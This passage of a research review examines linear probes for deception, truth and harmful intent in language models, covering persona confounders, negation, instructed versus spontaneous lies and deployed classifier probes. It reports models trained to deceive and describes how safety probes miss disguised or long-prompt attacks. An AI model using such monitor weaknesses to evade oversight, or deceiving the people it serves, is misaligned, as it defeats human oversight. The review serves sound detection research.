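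Each type also had only one prompt pair, so the experiment can't separate the type of deception from the wording of its prompt. A simple improvement would be to write five pairs for each type and check whether probes for the same type give similar scores. Even the test data came from prompts that told the model to behave in the matching way, so a probe could succeed by recognising similar instructions.

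Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested how well types defined by instructions carry over to uninstructed deception. One set of responses from Llama-3.1-70B followed instructions to be honest, fabricate or omit, and the instruction supplied the label. In the other set, the scenario gave the model a reason to deceive but didn't tell it to, and GPT-4.1 mini labelled the responses. Probes trained on the instructed responses recognised only 16% of the uninstructed fabrications and 39% of the omissions, though they classified 99.5% of the honest responses correctly. Probes trained on the uninstructed responses did much better on the instructed ones, at 100%, 92% and 94%.

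This suggests that a type-specific probe trained on instructions learns a lot about the instructions. The comparison isn't clean, because the scenarios changed along with the source of the labels, and the model rarely fabricated anything without being told to. The judge was also imperfect, agreeing with a human on 85% of fabrication ratings and 82% of omission ratings. A probe for the simpler distinction between honest and deceptive responses transferred better. With the best choice of tokens, Luikham's instruction-trained probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.89 on the unprompted responses.

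Natarajan and colleagues also trained probes on part of each test dataset and tested them on the rest. These probes reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations contain ample information for predicting these labels, even where the instruction-pair probes did badly. This makes low transfer hard to interpret, because each dataset may have its own kind of deception, or its own giveaway, such as a topic or phrase that correlates with the label.

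Poor transfer also doesn't rule out a general signal. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that truth probes trained on one domain failed on some kinds of lying, such as telling users what they want to hear, but that training on all the domains together restored strong performance. It explains this by proposing that models have both general and specialised directions. However, Cooney and colleagues found no general benefit from training on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied prompts. Median balanced accuracy went from 0.84 to 0.81, with gains for some models and losses for others. The experiment didn't match probes to types of lie, so it is evidence against these prompts as a general fix, but it doesn't test whether matching helps.

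I think the evidence supports a modest version of Natarajan and colleagues' conclusion, which is that different instructions produce usefully different probes and some of the differences persist on new examples. The evidence doesn't establish that the model has several kinds of deceptive intent, let alone that these match the 16 human types.

### Relabelling the same answers

Natarajan and colleagues changed the system prompts, so the activations changed along with the meaning of the labels, whereas the comparison between UD and SUD changed only the labels. The labels in Natarajan and colleagues' test datasets stayed the same. Their results can show that one probe predicts MASK's labels better than another, but not whether the model's activations fit one definition of deception better than another.

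Nobody seems to have published an experiment that labels the same transcripts under two definitions of deception and trains a probe on each set of labels, which would be the direct counterpart of the grammar experiment. Berger's experiment comes closest, with 97 questions that each have an honest answer, a lie and an answer that is misleading but not false. For "What is the diet of a hippopotamus?", the misleading answer is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey.

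Berger trained two truth probes for each of three models, one on single statements and one on statements that answered a question in a short dialogue. With Llama-3.1-8B, the single-statement probe flagged 84% of the lies, 54% of the misleading answers and 23% of the honest ones. The dialogue probe also flagged 84% of the lies, along with 74% of the misleading answers and 7% of the honest ones.

Berger's rates are enough to score the same probes under two definitions. A misleading answer is grouped with the honest ones if the target is lying, so flagging it is a mistake, but with the lies if the target is deception. The table gives the resulting balanced accuracy.

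| Model | Target | Single-statement probe | Dialogue probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Lying | 73% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Deception | 73% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Lying | 76% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Deception | 74% | 83% |
| Mistral-7B | Lying | 69% | 57% |
| Mistral-7B | Deception | 70% | 78% |

In all three models, the single-statement probe is better at detecting lying and the dialogue probe is better at detecting deception. The answers and activations are the same for both targets, so changing the definition alone reverses which probe looks better.

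This still doesn't show which definition fits the models. Berger trained both probes on true and false statements, not on labels for deception, and inserted the answers instead of letting the models write them. Many of the misleading answers also don't address the question, so the dialogue probe may have learned to detect irrelevance.

Jayabahu scored the same probe under two labels in a simpler setting. A model has a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those conversations could be tracking either. With rivals the two are opposites, so the probe's AUCs for them must add up to 1. In a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned to deceive rivals every time, the final-layer probe had an AUC of 0.006 for the true bit, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed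 answer. Probes trained on conversations with both allies and rivals recovered the true bit perfectly, so the 0.006 doesn't mean that the model had stopped representing it.

Jayabahu's design shows that a proper comparison of definitions would need transcripts with many cases that count as deception under one definition but not another, although its own two labels are not rival definitions of deception. Such cases include misleading truths, requested fiction and false statements that the model believes. Most existing training data has few of them because it consists of clear lies and clearly honest statements.

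## Truth probes when truth is separated from what usually accompanies it

Researchers have to choose which statements to label for a truth probe, even though "true" seems easier to label than "deceptive" because a city's location doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) defined truth as the truth or falsehood of a factual statement. They excluded dishonest opinions and false statements made because of an instruction, and built most of their datasets from simple claims such as "The city of Baghdad is in China". They acknowledge that they can't distinguish "true" from "widely believed" for such claims.

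Rival definitions become a problem again when claims are less simple. For one test, Marks and Tegmark used statements that people had labelled true or false, leaving out those labelled "neither" and any that the labelers disagreed about. One of the remaining statements, "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", is labelled "true", which a botanist would agree with but a cook wouldn't.

### Negated statements

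In an early study, Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements formed visibly separate groups in the activations of the two larger LLaMA-2 models they tested. In those models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" could distinguish correct translations of Spanish words from incorrect ones with over 95% accuracy.

True statements tend to be likely, so Marks and Tegmark checked whether the probes were just detecting likely text. For statements about cities, the correlation between truth and the probability the largest model gave the text was 0.85. For the negated statements, it was −0.63, because the model still gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some of the datasets where likely statements are often false,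 so the truth probes must have used more than likelihood.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that their probes were 82.6% accurate on scientific facts but only 40.8% accurate on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated versions to just 52.6%.

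They also tested a method that needs no truth labels. It takes a statement and its negation, and trains a probe to give them two confident probabilities that add up to 1. The probe mostly learned which sentence contained the negation. At the last layer it gave affirmative sentences an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, and its accuracy was 55%. Levinstein and Herrmann explain why more demanding consistency rules wouldn't solve the problem. For any statement x and any property P,

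Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1.

A probe for "true and commonly believed" obeys the rules of probability as well as a probe for "true" does, so training a probe without labels doesn't ensure that it finds truth.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negated statements with two directions. In simplified form, their account is

activation = average + τg + τsp.

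Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction g separates true from false statements whether or not they are negated, while the separation along p reverses for negated statements.

A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction g + p. True and false negated statements differ along g − p, so the probe's score for a negated statement, relative to the average, is

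τ(g + p) · (g − p) = τ(|g|² − |p|²).

If p is longer than g, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels p and leaves g. Bürger and colleagues used a probe trained this way to classify a model's answers in 52 more realistic lying scenarios, with 93.8% accuracy.

The product τs is 1 exactly when the sentence pairs a city with its own country, whether or not the sentence is negated. The direction p may therefore represent something like the "close association" that Marks and Tegmark suggest, rather than truth. A researcher who labelled only affirmative sentences would have called p a truth direction.

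*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that the balance between g and p changes across the model's layers. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, p accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and g for 9%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 33%, and g dominated in later layers. As the formula predicts, a probe trained on affirmative statements had an AUC near 0 on negated ones at layers 4 to 10, but worked well on them in the middle layers. The paper concludes that the two directions reflect a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions.

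In a forum discussion of *Truth is Universal*, Bürger accepted that the general direction g could itself be a combination of other features. He pointed out that g works on new topics and in realistic scenarios, so it is less likely to be an artifact of the training sentences.

### A third label

All these probes sort statements into true and false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that models need a third option because they often lack the relevant information. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false on any map, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training has no view about it. If K is what the model has learned, they count a statement φ as

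- true if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ,
- false if P(not φ | K) ≥ ξ,
- neither if both probabilities fall below their thresholds, ζ and ξ.

They wrote true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and used invented names for statements that were neither, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They tested 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. To let older two-way probes abstain, they used held-out examples to work out which labels were plausible for each statement, and counted the statement as neither if both labels or no label was plausible. The two-way probes still often confidently classified statements about invented places as true or false. Probes trained on all three labels did much better.

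This is a good reason to distrust a two-way probe on subjects the model may know nothing about. It is weaker evidence that models have a "neither" category, because the third class could just as well be "contains an unfamiliar name". Only the three-way probes had such names in their training data. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that invented names need further validation as a stand-in for missing knowledge, and suggest using statements about events after a model's training. Such statements could combine familiar names with facts the model can't know.

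They also report that truth and falsehood aren't exact opposites in the activations. They trained one probe to separate true statements from everything else and another to do the same for false statements. Exactly opposite directions would have a cosine similarity of −1, but the two probes' directions were less opposed than that, especially for the best probe.

The third class could produce this result by itself. Suppose the average activations for true and false statements are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so they are exact opposites, and the average for invented names is at (0, h). A simple "true" probe would use the direction from the average of the other two classes to the true class, which is (1.5, −h/2). For the "false" probe it is (−1.5, −h/2). The cosine similarity between them is

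(h² − 9) / (h² + 9).

The cosine between the two probes is −1 when h is 0 and 0 when h is 3. So if unfamiliar names change the activations enough, the two probes will be at right angles even though truth and falsehood lie on one line. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's best probe also had to separate the words that complete a claim from the words before them, which probably gave both directions another shared component.

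### Fifteen personas who deny the facts

A model can also write as a character who holds false beliefs, so it is unclear whose truth a probe should detect. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which several agents answered equations in an artificial arithmetic, truthfully or untruthfully. Probes predicted truthfulness on new operations better when the model's training data included a truthful persona that several agents shared. A general distinction between true and false may therefore depend partly on how the training text groups its speakers.

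*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested truth and deception probes on 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Most of the prompts are as short as "You are a staunch flat-earther", and none specifies how to answer a particular question. Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as a persona, for a total of 8,916 answers. For example, the assistant said that the 1969 Moon landing was real, and the conspiracy theorist said that the government had filmed it on a Hollywood set. A language model screened the answers, and the first author checked the ones that passed.

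Von Klinski and colleagues label an answer by comparing it with the model's "default belief", the position that the helpful assistant consistently takes when it has no incentive to lie. The flat-earther's answers therefore count as lies even though they are in character. The researchers chose this definition for safety reasons, because a false answer can harm a user whatever caused it. They also discarded questions that the assistant got wrong, so "what the assistant believes" and "what is true" give the same labels throughout the dataset. We therefore can't tell from a high score which of the two a probe detects.

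The researchers tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. On Llama-3.3-70B, most had AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every true answer followed the assistant prompt and every false one followed a persona prompt, so a probe could have scored well by detecting the prompt. They therefore inserted both answers after the same persona prompt. For example, the conspiracy theorist's prompt came before both the statement that the Moon landing was real and the statement that it was staged.

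An instruction-pair probe's score fell from 0.862 to 0.438 under this control. The probe from Cooney and colleagues, which reads the model's answer to "did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328. Scores barely changed for a probe trained on true and false statements in chat format (0.899 to 0.885) and one trained on truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompts (0.906 to 0.901).

Inserting an answer that the model wouldn't have given might distort a probe's output whether or not the answer is true. To check this, von Klinski and colleagues also put both answers after the assistant prompt. The "did you lie?" probe's score rose to 0.991 and the instruction-pair probe's score rose to 0.819, so the persona prompt must cause much of the drop.

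With a shared persona prompt, the answer that agrees with the assistant's default belief always contradicts the persona's. An AUC of 0.328 for the assistant's belief is therefore an AUC of 0.672 for the persona's, so the probe does fairly well if truth is defined as what the persona believes. It might be tracking that belief, or something else that distinguishes an in-character answer.

### Likelihood, belief and obedience

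Von Klinski and colleagues suspected three confounders and built a test for each, in which the true answer lacks the property that usually accompanies truth.

- **Likelihood:** The model plays a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. After many rounds it is asked whether 11 is prime, and "no" is now the more likely answer.
- **Persona's belief:** The model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt allows the reply to agree or disagree with her. The true answer, 42, contradicts her belief.
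- **Instruction compliance:** The model has to give 7 + 6 as a number in square brackets. The true answer is "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the false one is "[11]", which follows it.

The table gives AUCs for Llama-3.3-70B, with true answers as the positive examples.

| What the probe's training data contrasts | Separate prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
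| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| True and false statements, chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Honest and deceptive role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
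| Answers to "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

Every probe but the last scored below chance on compliance. The last scored 0.956, but this doesn't show that it is a good probe, because it ranked every false answer above every true one in the test with Nora. Von Klinski and colleagues treat it as inverted. The failure on compliance was less widespread in the other models. The probe trained on replies to the same prompt scored 0.989 on Gemma 3, and the "did you lie?" probe scored 0.990 on Gemma 4.

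A probe can score near zero on this test even if its output depends on truth. Suppose a probe adds *a* points for a true answer and *b* points for following the instruction. It then gives "(13)" a score of *a* and "[11]" a score of *b*, so it ranks the false answer higher whenever *b* is larger than *a*. Testing "[13]" and "(11)" as well would show the size of each effect.

These scores may also be evidence about the model's own categories. In ordinary chats, a good answer is both true and in the requested format. A model trained to give good answers could have a broad category like "the answer the assistant should give here", which depends partly on truth. Probes trained on everyday examples of truth would then find that category, because their labels don't distinguish it from truth.

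### Training a probe on disobedient truths

Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe to separate truth from obedience and likelihood. They started with true and false statements in chat format, both affirmative and negated, and added questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. In one example, the model is told to answer "no" to every question and is asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers inserted "yes" and "no" in turn as the reply and labelled "yes" honest. The models assigned over 99% of the probability to the instructed false answers, so the true answers went against the instructions and were very unlikely.

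The new probe scored 0.980 on Llama's persona answers with separate prompts and 0.976 with the shared persona prompt. It also scored 1.000 on all three confounder tests. The researchers call this unsurprising because they designed the training data to remove those confounders. The persona result is more impressive because the training data included no flat-earther or medieval physician personas.

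On the shared-persona test, much of the improvement over the older truth probe came from changing which token the probe reads. The older probe read the last token of the statement and scored 0.607. Reading the marker that ends the model's turn instead raised the score to 0.898. Switching to chat format changed it little, to 0.885, and adding the disobedient answers raised it to 0.976. But on the compliance test, the disobedient answers accounted for nearly all of the improvement, raising the score from 0.105 to 1.000.

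These answers separate definitions that had previously produced the same labels, as tomatoes would in a dataset of carrots and apples. The probe worked on unfamiliar personas, so it probably didn't memorise its examples, and its success suggests that the activations contain a fairly general distinction between factual and false answers. But von Klinski and colleagues didn't intervene on the direction they found, so their results don't show that the models use it. The evidence that the probe fits a more precise label well is stronger than the evidence that it recovers the model's own category of truth.

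The test would be more informative if researchers also trained the same kind of probe to detect whether an answer agrees with the current persona, using both assistant and persona prompts. If this probe did equally well, the activations would support both definitions of truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. It describes a probe that separates falsehoods people believed in a past era from other falsehoods. This probe's direction was almost at right angles to a truth probe's, so being accepted in an era and being true seem to be separate signals.

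Fictional personas were the hardest for the new probe. With the shared prompt, its AUC for a wizard from the Harry Potter books was 0.892 on Llama and only 0.693 on Gemma 3. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models were trained on so much text about these fictional worlds that facts about them have become entangled with facts about the real world. The label is also less natural here. When asked whether a winged horse is a living animal, the wizard gives an answer that is true in his world, and readers often call such statements true without believing that winged horses exist.

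Von Klinski and colleagues warn that many more confounders probably exist. Their best evidence is the "did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4. It scored at least 0.990 on all three confounder tests and 1.000 on persona answers with separate prompts, but only 0.171 with the shared persona prompt. Its ranking must have been reversed by something other than the three tested properties, or by one of them in a form that wasn't tested.

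### When the context changes

The label "true" becomes ambiguous when a statement follows other text. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three beliefs a probe might measure, using the statement "In New York, days are shortest in December" after a premise that denies that December is in winter there. A prior belief ignores the premise. A conditional belief takes the premise as given, so the statement should become less likely. A marginal belief depends on the model's own estimate of whether the premise is true, so asserting or denying the premise should make no difference.

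Schouten and colleagues compared probes by dividing each probe's errors by the amount a relevant premise moved its score. Suppose a probe gives a statement 0.70 by itself, 0.90 after a supporting premise and 0.80 after an unrelated one. The supporting premise moved the score by 0.20 and the unrelated one by 0.10, so the error is 0.10 / 0.20, or 0.5. They also tried premises made of random characters.

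In tests on Llama 2 and OLMo models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, the probes generally responded to context, but irrelevant text often changed their scores too. In a second experiment, moving a premise's activation along the truth direction tended to shift the following statement's position along that direction. This is better evidence that the models use these directions, and it suggests that they do so when drawing conclusions from earlier text.

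Adding a short question to a statement can change the direction a truth probe finds. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on bare statements and on the same statements after "Is the following correct?" The two sets of directions had low cosine similarity, and probes trained on bare statements did not transfer well to the question format. Truth also became decodable at later layers when the model had to count or calculate. A change of format doesn't always hurt a probe this much. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports that a truth probe trained on plain text still had an AUC of 0.92 in chat format on Llama-3.3-70B, and 0.99 on Qwen 3 8B.

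Truth probes may have even more trouble with longer conversations. Von Klinski and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues, which found that truth representations can change greatly during a conversation. Von Klinski's team tested only single exchanges in which a prompt sets the persona at the start, but models often adopt harmful personas gradually, over many turns. A probe could therefore become unreliable partway through a conversation even if the model still distinguished true from false. Researchers could check for this by inserting statements known to be true or false at several points and testing whether the probe still ranks them correctly.

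## Probes for harmful intent and the policies that define harm

A request may be called "harmful" because its topic is dangerous, the user has a bad purpose, it is likely to cause damage, it breaks a developer's written policy, or the model tends to refuse it. Requests often have some of these properties without the others. "How do I kill a Python process?" has an alarming verb, but the user only wants to close a program. Breaking into a network is a dangerous topic, but the user may be a consultant the network's owner has hired to find weaknesses, and a model may still refuse to help.

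### Four requests under two policies

MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs a benchmark that tests chat models for 12 kinds of hazard. The hazards listed in *AILuminate* include nonviolent crimes, privacy, defamation and specialized advice. Anthropic has published the rules for the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests to its model Claude Fable 5. These rules sort requests into prohibited, high-risk, low-risk and benign uses, and name some topics the classifiers don't cover. The table applies both sets of definitions to four requests. MLCommons grades responses, so its column assumes the model gives a full answer.

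| Request | MLCommons | Anthropic's cyber rules |
|---|---|---|
| "Write a donation appeal for a charity I made up" | Hazard (nonviolent crime) | Not covered |
| "Test my client's network for ways in, as our contract allows" | No hazard, if the test is lawful | High-risk, blocked |
| "Find out where my old landlord lives now" | Hazard (privacy), if the address isn't public and could put him at risk | Low-risk, often allowed |
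| "How did hackers get into Equifax in 2017?" | No hazard | Benign, allowed |

The two columns agree only about Equifax. They differ on the charity mostly because Anthropic's cyber classifiers leave out scams that don't involve malware. Anthropic accepts that tests like the network test are part of normal security work, but it blocks them until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts. It also blocks some low-risk requests as a "safety margin", so even within one company "blocked" and "harmful" are different labels.

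Small differences in wording can also change what counts as harmful. Under MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, medical advice is a hazard if it comes without a disclaimer. The category with the same name in a glossary from Moderation API, a content-moderation company, rules out specialized medical advice altogether. A guide to the MLCommons categories from the AI Alliance describes privacy violations as responses that demean people for their personal characteristics, which sounds more like hate speech and may be a mistake. A labeler who followed that description would not flag the request about the landlord.

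### How far labelers disagree

Kramár and colleagues' results for Gemini can be read as a measure of disagreement between labelers. The researchers gave three Gemini models a written instruction for detecting cyberattacks, compared the models' verdicts with security experts' labels, and scored their probes against the same labels.

| Classifier | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attack requests missed |
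|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.1% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 25.5% | 11.4% |
| Selected probe | 6.7% | 8.6% |

Pro was more lenient than Flash, and neither model's threshold for harm matched the experts'. Eight other instructions brought no significant improvement. All three models flagged less than 1% of ordinary traffic, so the disagreement was mostly over requests on dangerous topics that may or may not have a bad purpose. The probe did at least as well as every Gemini model in both columns, probably because it had learned from experts' labels while the Gemini models had only an instruction. The experts may have made some of the errors, since Kramár and colleagues suspect that their data contains mislabelled examples.

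### What probes learn from ready-made datasets

Many researchers combine a published collection of harmful requests with a collection of ordinary ones, and label requests by which collection they came from instead of judging each one individually. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes trained this way on seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

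The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out requests from the same collections, but they caught 0–43% of harmful requests from two other collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was 84–100% accurate on the original collections, so high accuracy there required little understanding of harm.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace only the harmful part of each request, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes on three of the models flagged 63–92% of these harmless requests as harmful. When GPT-4o also rephrased the requests, the probes that were tested correctly classified 83–100% as harmless. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing of the harmful collections. They also flagged 40–80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, like the one about the Python process.

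A badly placed threshold can't fully explain the probes' failures, though it could produce a catch rate of 0% even if a probe ranked requests well. With one of the two training sets, probes on four of the seven models flagged harmless requests from another collection, Dolly, more often than AdvBench's harmful ones. The probe on Llama-3.1-70B, for example, flagged 5.4% of Dolly's requests and 0.4% of AdvBench's.

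When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether requests were safe, the models were 96.5–100% accurate on the same kinds of data. Wang and colleagues conclude that superficial learning is inherent to probing, because other classifiers and layers failed in similar ways. I think that goes too far, because none of their probes were trained on harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones, whereas the Gemini probes were trained on harmless questions that resemble attacks.

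Maruyama and Pace studied 39 snapshots of Olmo 3 7B, taken from the start of its training to the end. They built directions from the difference between average activations for harmful and harmless requests. On ordinary test data, AUC was very high even before the model had learned anything, so it must have reflected the words in the requests. On Wang and colleagues' pairs with matching structure, AUC started near chance and tended to rise as training went on. The model had therefore learned something that helps separate harmful requests from harmless ones with the same structure.

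Asking the model to classify a request also makes probes generalise better. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) appended a short instruction to each request, read the activation at its end, and tested each probe on datasets it hadn't been trained on. On Llama-3.1-8B, asking whether the input was "malicious" or "benign" raised average AUC by 3.8 points. Asking the model to label it "A" or "B", with no explanation of either letter, raised it by 3.6. Naming the category therefore made little difference to how well the probes ranked malicious requests above benign ones, though it helped them catch more attacks at a very low false-alarm rate. The probe's training labels defined "malicious", and David and Fomin don't claim that their probes detect actual harmfulness.

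### One harm direction or many?

If a model had a single category of harm, probes for different kinds of harm should point in nearly the same direction. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B for 55 kinds of harm, from employment scams to weapons. At all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the combined squared length of the 55 probes' weight vectors.

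The choice of harmless examples could produce this result by itself. Every probe compared one kind of harmful request with ordinary requests from Alpaca, a general collection. The direction for kind k is then roughly

w_k = c + d_k,

where c is whatever separates the harmful collection as a whole from Alpaca, and d_k is particular to that kind of harm. Suppose c has length 5 and each d_k has length 1, all at right angles to one another. One direction then accounts for 96% of the total, even though each kind of harm has its own direction as well. And c includes differences in style and vocabulary along with any general sense of harm. Comparing kinds of harm with one another would remove it, since w_j − w_k = d_j − d_k.

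The probes' behaviour on other text suggests that style and vocabulary affect their scores. Their average accuracy fell from 90% on held-out requests to 65% on new collections. The weapons probe's ten highest-scoring words included "Talal", "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "the", all of which were also in the top ten for data theft.

Maruyama and Pace also used Alpaca for the harmless requests but came to a different conclusion. They used seven harm categories, with 1,000 training requests for each, and found directions that were related but distinct. The directions for violence and nonviolent crime were close to a general harm direction, while privacy was the clearest outlier. Some of this arrangement was already present in the untrained model, so it must come partly from the wording of the requests. They leave open whether privacy stands apart because of the dataset, the annotators or the model.

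### Harmfulness and refusal

The best experiments on this bundle of properties separate harmfulness from refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused, along with the usual cases of refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some formatting tokens.

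Harmful requests tended to group together at the end of the request, whether or not the model then refused them. At the end of the prompt, requests were grouped by the model's response instead. A probe trained on "harmful" labels could therefore find either property, depending on the token it reads. *HARC* (2026) explains that earlier researchers had obtained their "refusal direction" by comparing harmful with harmless requests at the end of the prompt.

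In slides on the work, Zhao and colleagues report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2. On its own, this is weak evidence that the directions represent different concepts. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found that different extraction methods gave very different harm directions in 12 models, yet each direction still separated harmful from harmless requests on the activations used by the other methods, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99.

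Steering gives better evidence. Pushing activations along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed a task where the two would have different effects. They added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

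A reader commenting on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers' forum summary, pointed out that answering "No" to a question about a request's likely consequences isn't a refusal. The researchers accepted that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by making the model produce words typical of refusals. This fits their example of a request about a bomb, where refusal steering changed the correct answer, "Certainly", to "No". The harmfulness and refusal directions clearly do different things, but because the question is about consequences, the result doesn't show that the harmfulness direction tracks the user's purpose or a policy.

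The last token of the request may also be a confounder. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) applied the same method to its own models and found that the identity of this token explained the harm direction's readings in 71 of 75 training runs. This doesn't undo Zhao and colleagues' steering results, which come from other models, but anyone who reads a probe at that position should check whether harmful and harmless requests end the same way.

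Refusal also covers more than one property. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including safety refusals and responses to incomplete requests.

### Probes in deployed systems

Google claims that its Gemini probes detect requests that security experts would call attacks, but it doesn't claim that they show how Gemini itself categorizes those requests.

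In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's labels are based on a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is allowed, here concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models use the rules to generate training conversations. A classifier built from Claude Sonnet 4 scores each conversation, and the probe learns to predict those scores from Sonnet 4's activations. Training the probe on the original yes-or-no labels instead gave similar results.

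The labels apply to whole conversations, but the probe has to score a response while the model is still writing it. If a harmful and a harmless conversation start with the same harmless paragraph, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 on that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give more weight in training to the points where the probe's harm score is highest, so that a low score on the opening isn't penalized.

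In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of conversations to a larger classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05%. In over 1,700 hours of testing, people hired to attack the system found one serious weakness. Fortune (2026) reported that by February 2026 Anthropic was also using probes to flag possible cyber misuse of Claude as it happened.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the probes' readings to Claude's "gut intuitions" and suggests that the activations reflect something like "this seems harmful". One piece of evidence is that the probe's scores agreed less with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and that combining the probe with a classifier caught more attacks. These results show that the activations add useful information, but not that this information is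 a judgement of harm. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, so it may have been responding partly to topic.

### When the policy is the target

The strongest reply to the worry that probes recover the labeler's taxonomy is that a filter is supposed to do so. A probe that found Claude's own idea of harm could be a worse filter. It might flag the appeal for the invented charity, which the cyber rules leave to other safeguards, and allow the network test, which they block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Willison, 2025) quotes Anthropic's original paper on a related advantage, that developers can respond to new threats by updating the constitution.

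I find this reply convincing for requests like those in the training data. It is weaker for new kinds of request, because the labels don't determine what the probe does with them. The selected Gemini probe had learned the experts' verdicts on familiar cases, but not all of the reasons behind them. It and Gemini 2.5 Flash both missed 8.6% of short, plain attacks, but when another model had rewritten attacks to look like part of something else, the probe missed 42.5% and Flash missed 20.7%.

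Probes can also fail this way because of their design rather than their categories. A simple linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 99.1% of attacks placed in very long prompts, while the selected probe missed 3.0%. Averaging probably diluted the signal from a short attack among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens.

The policies that define harm also change. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* listed 13 hazard categories, the next version of the benchmark had 12, and Anthropic expects to revise its cyber rules. When a policy changes, developers can relabel their examples and retrain a probe with little effort, provided the activations contain the new distinction.

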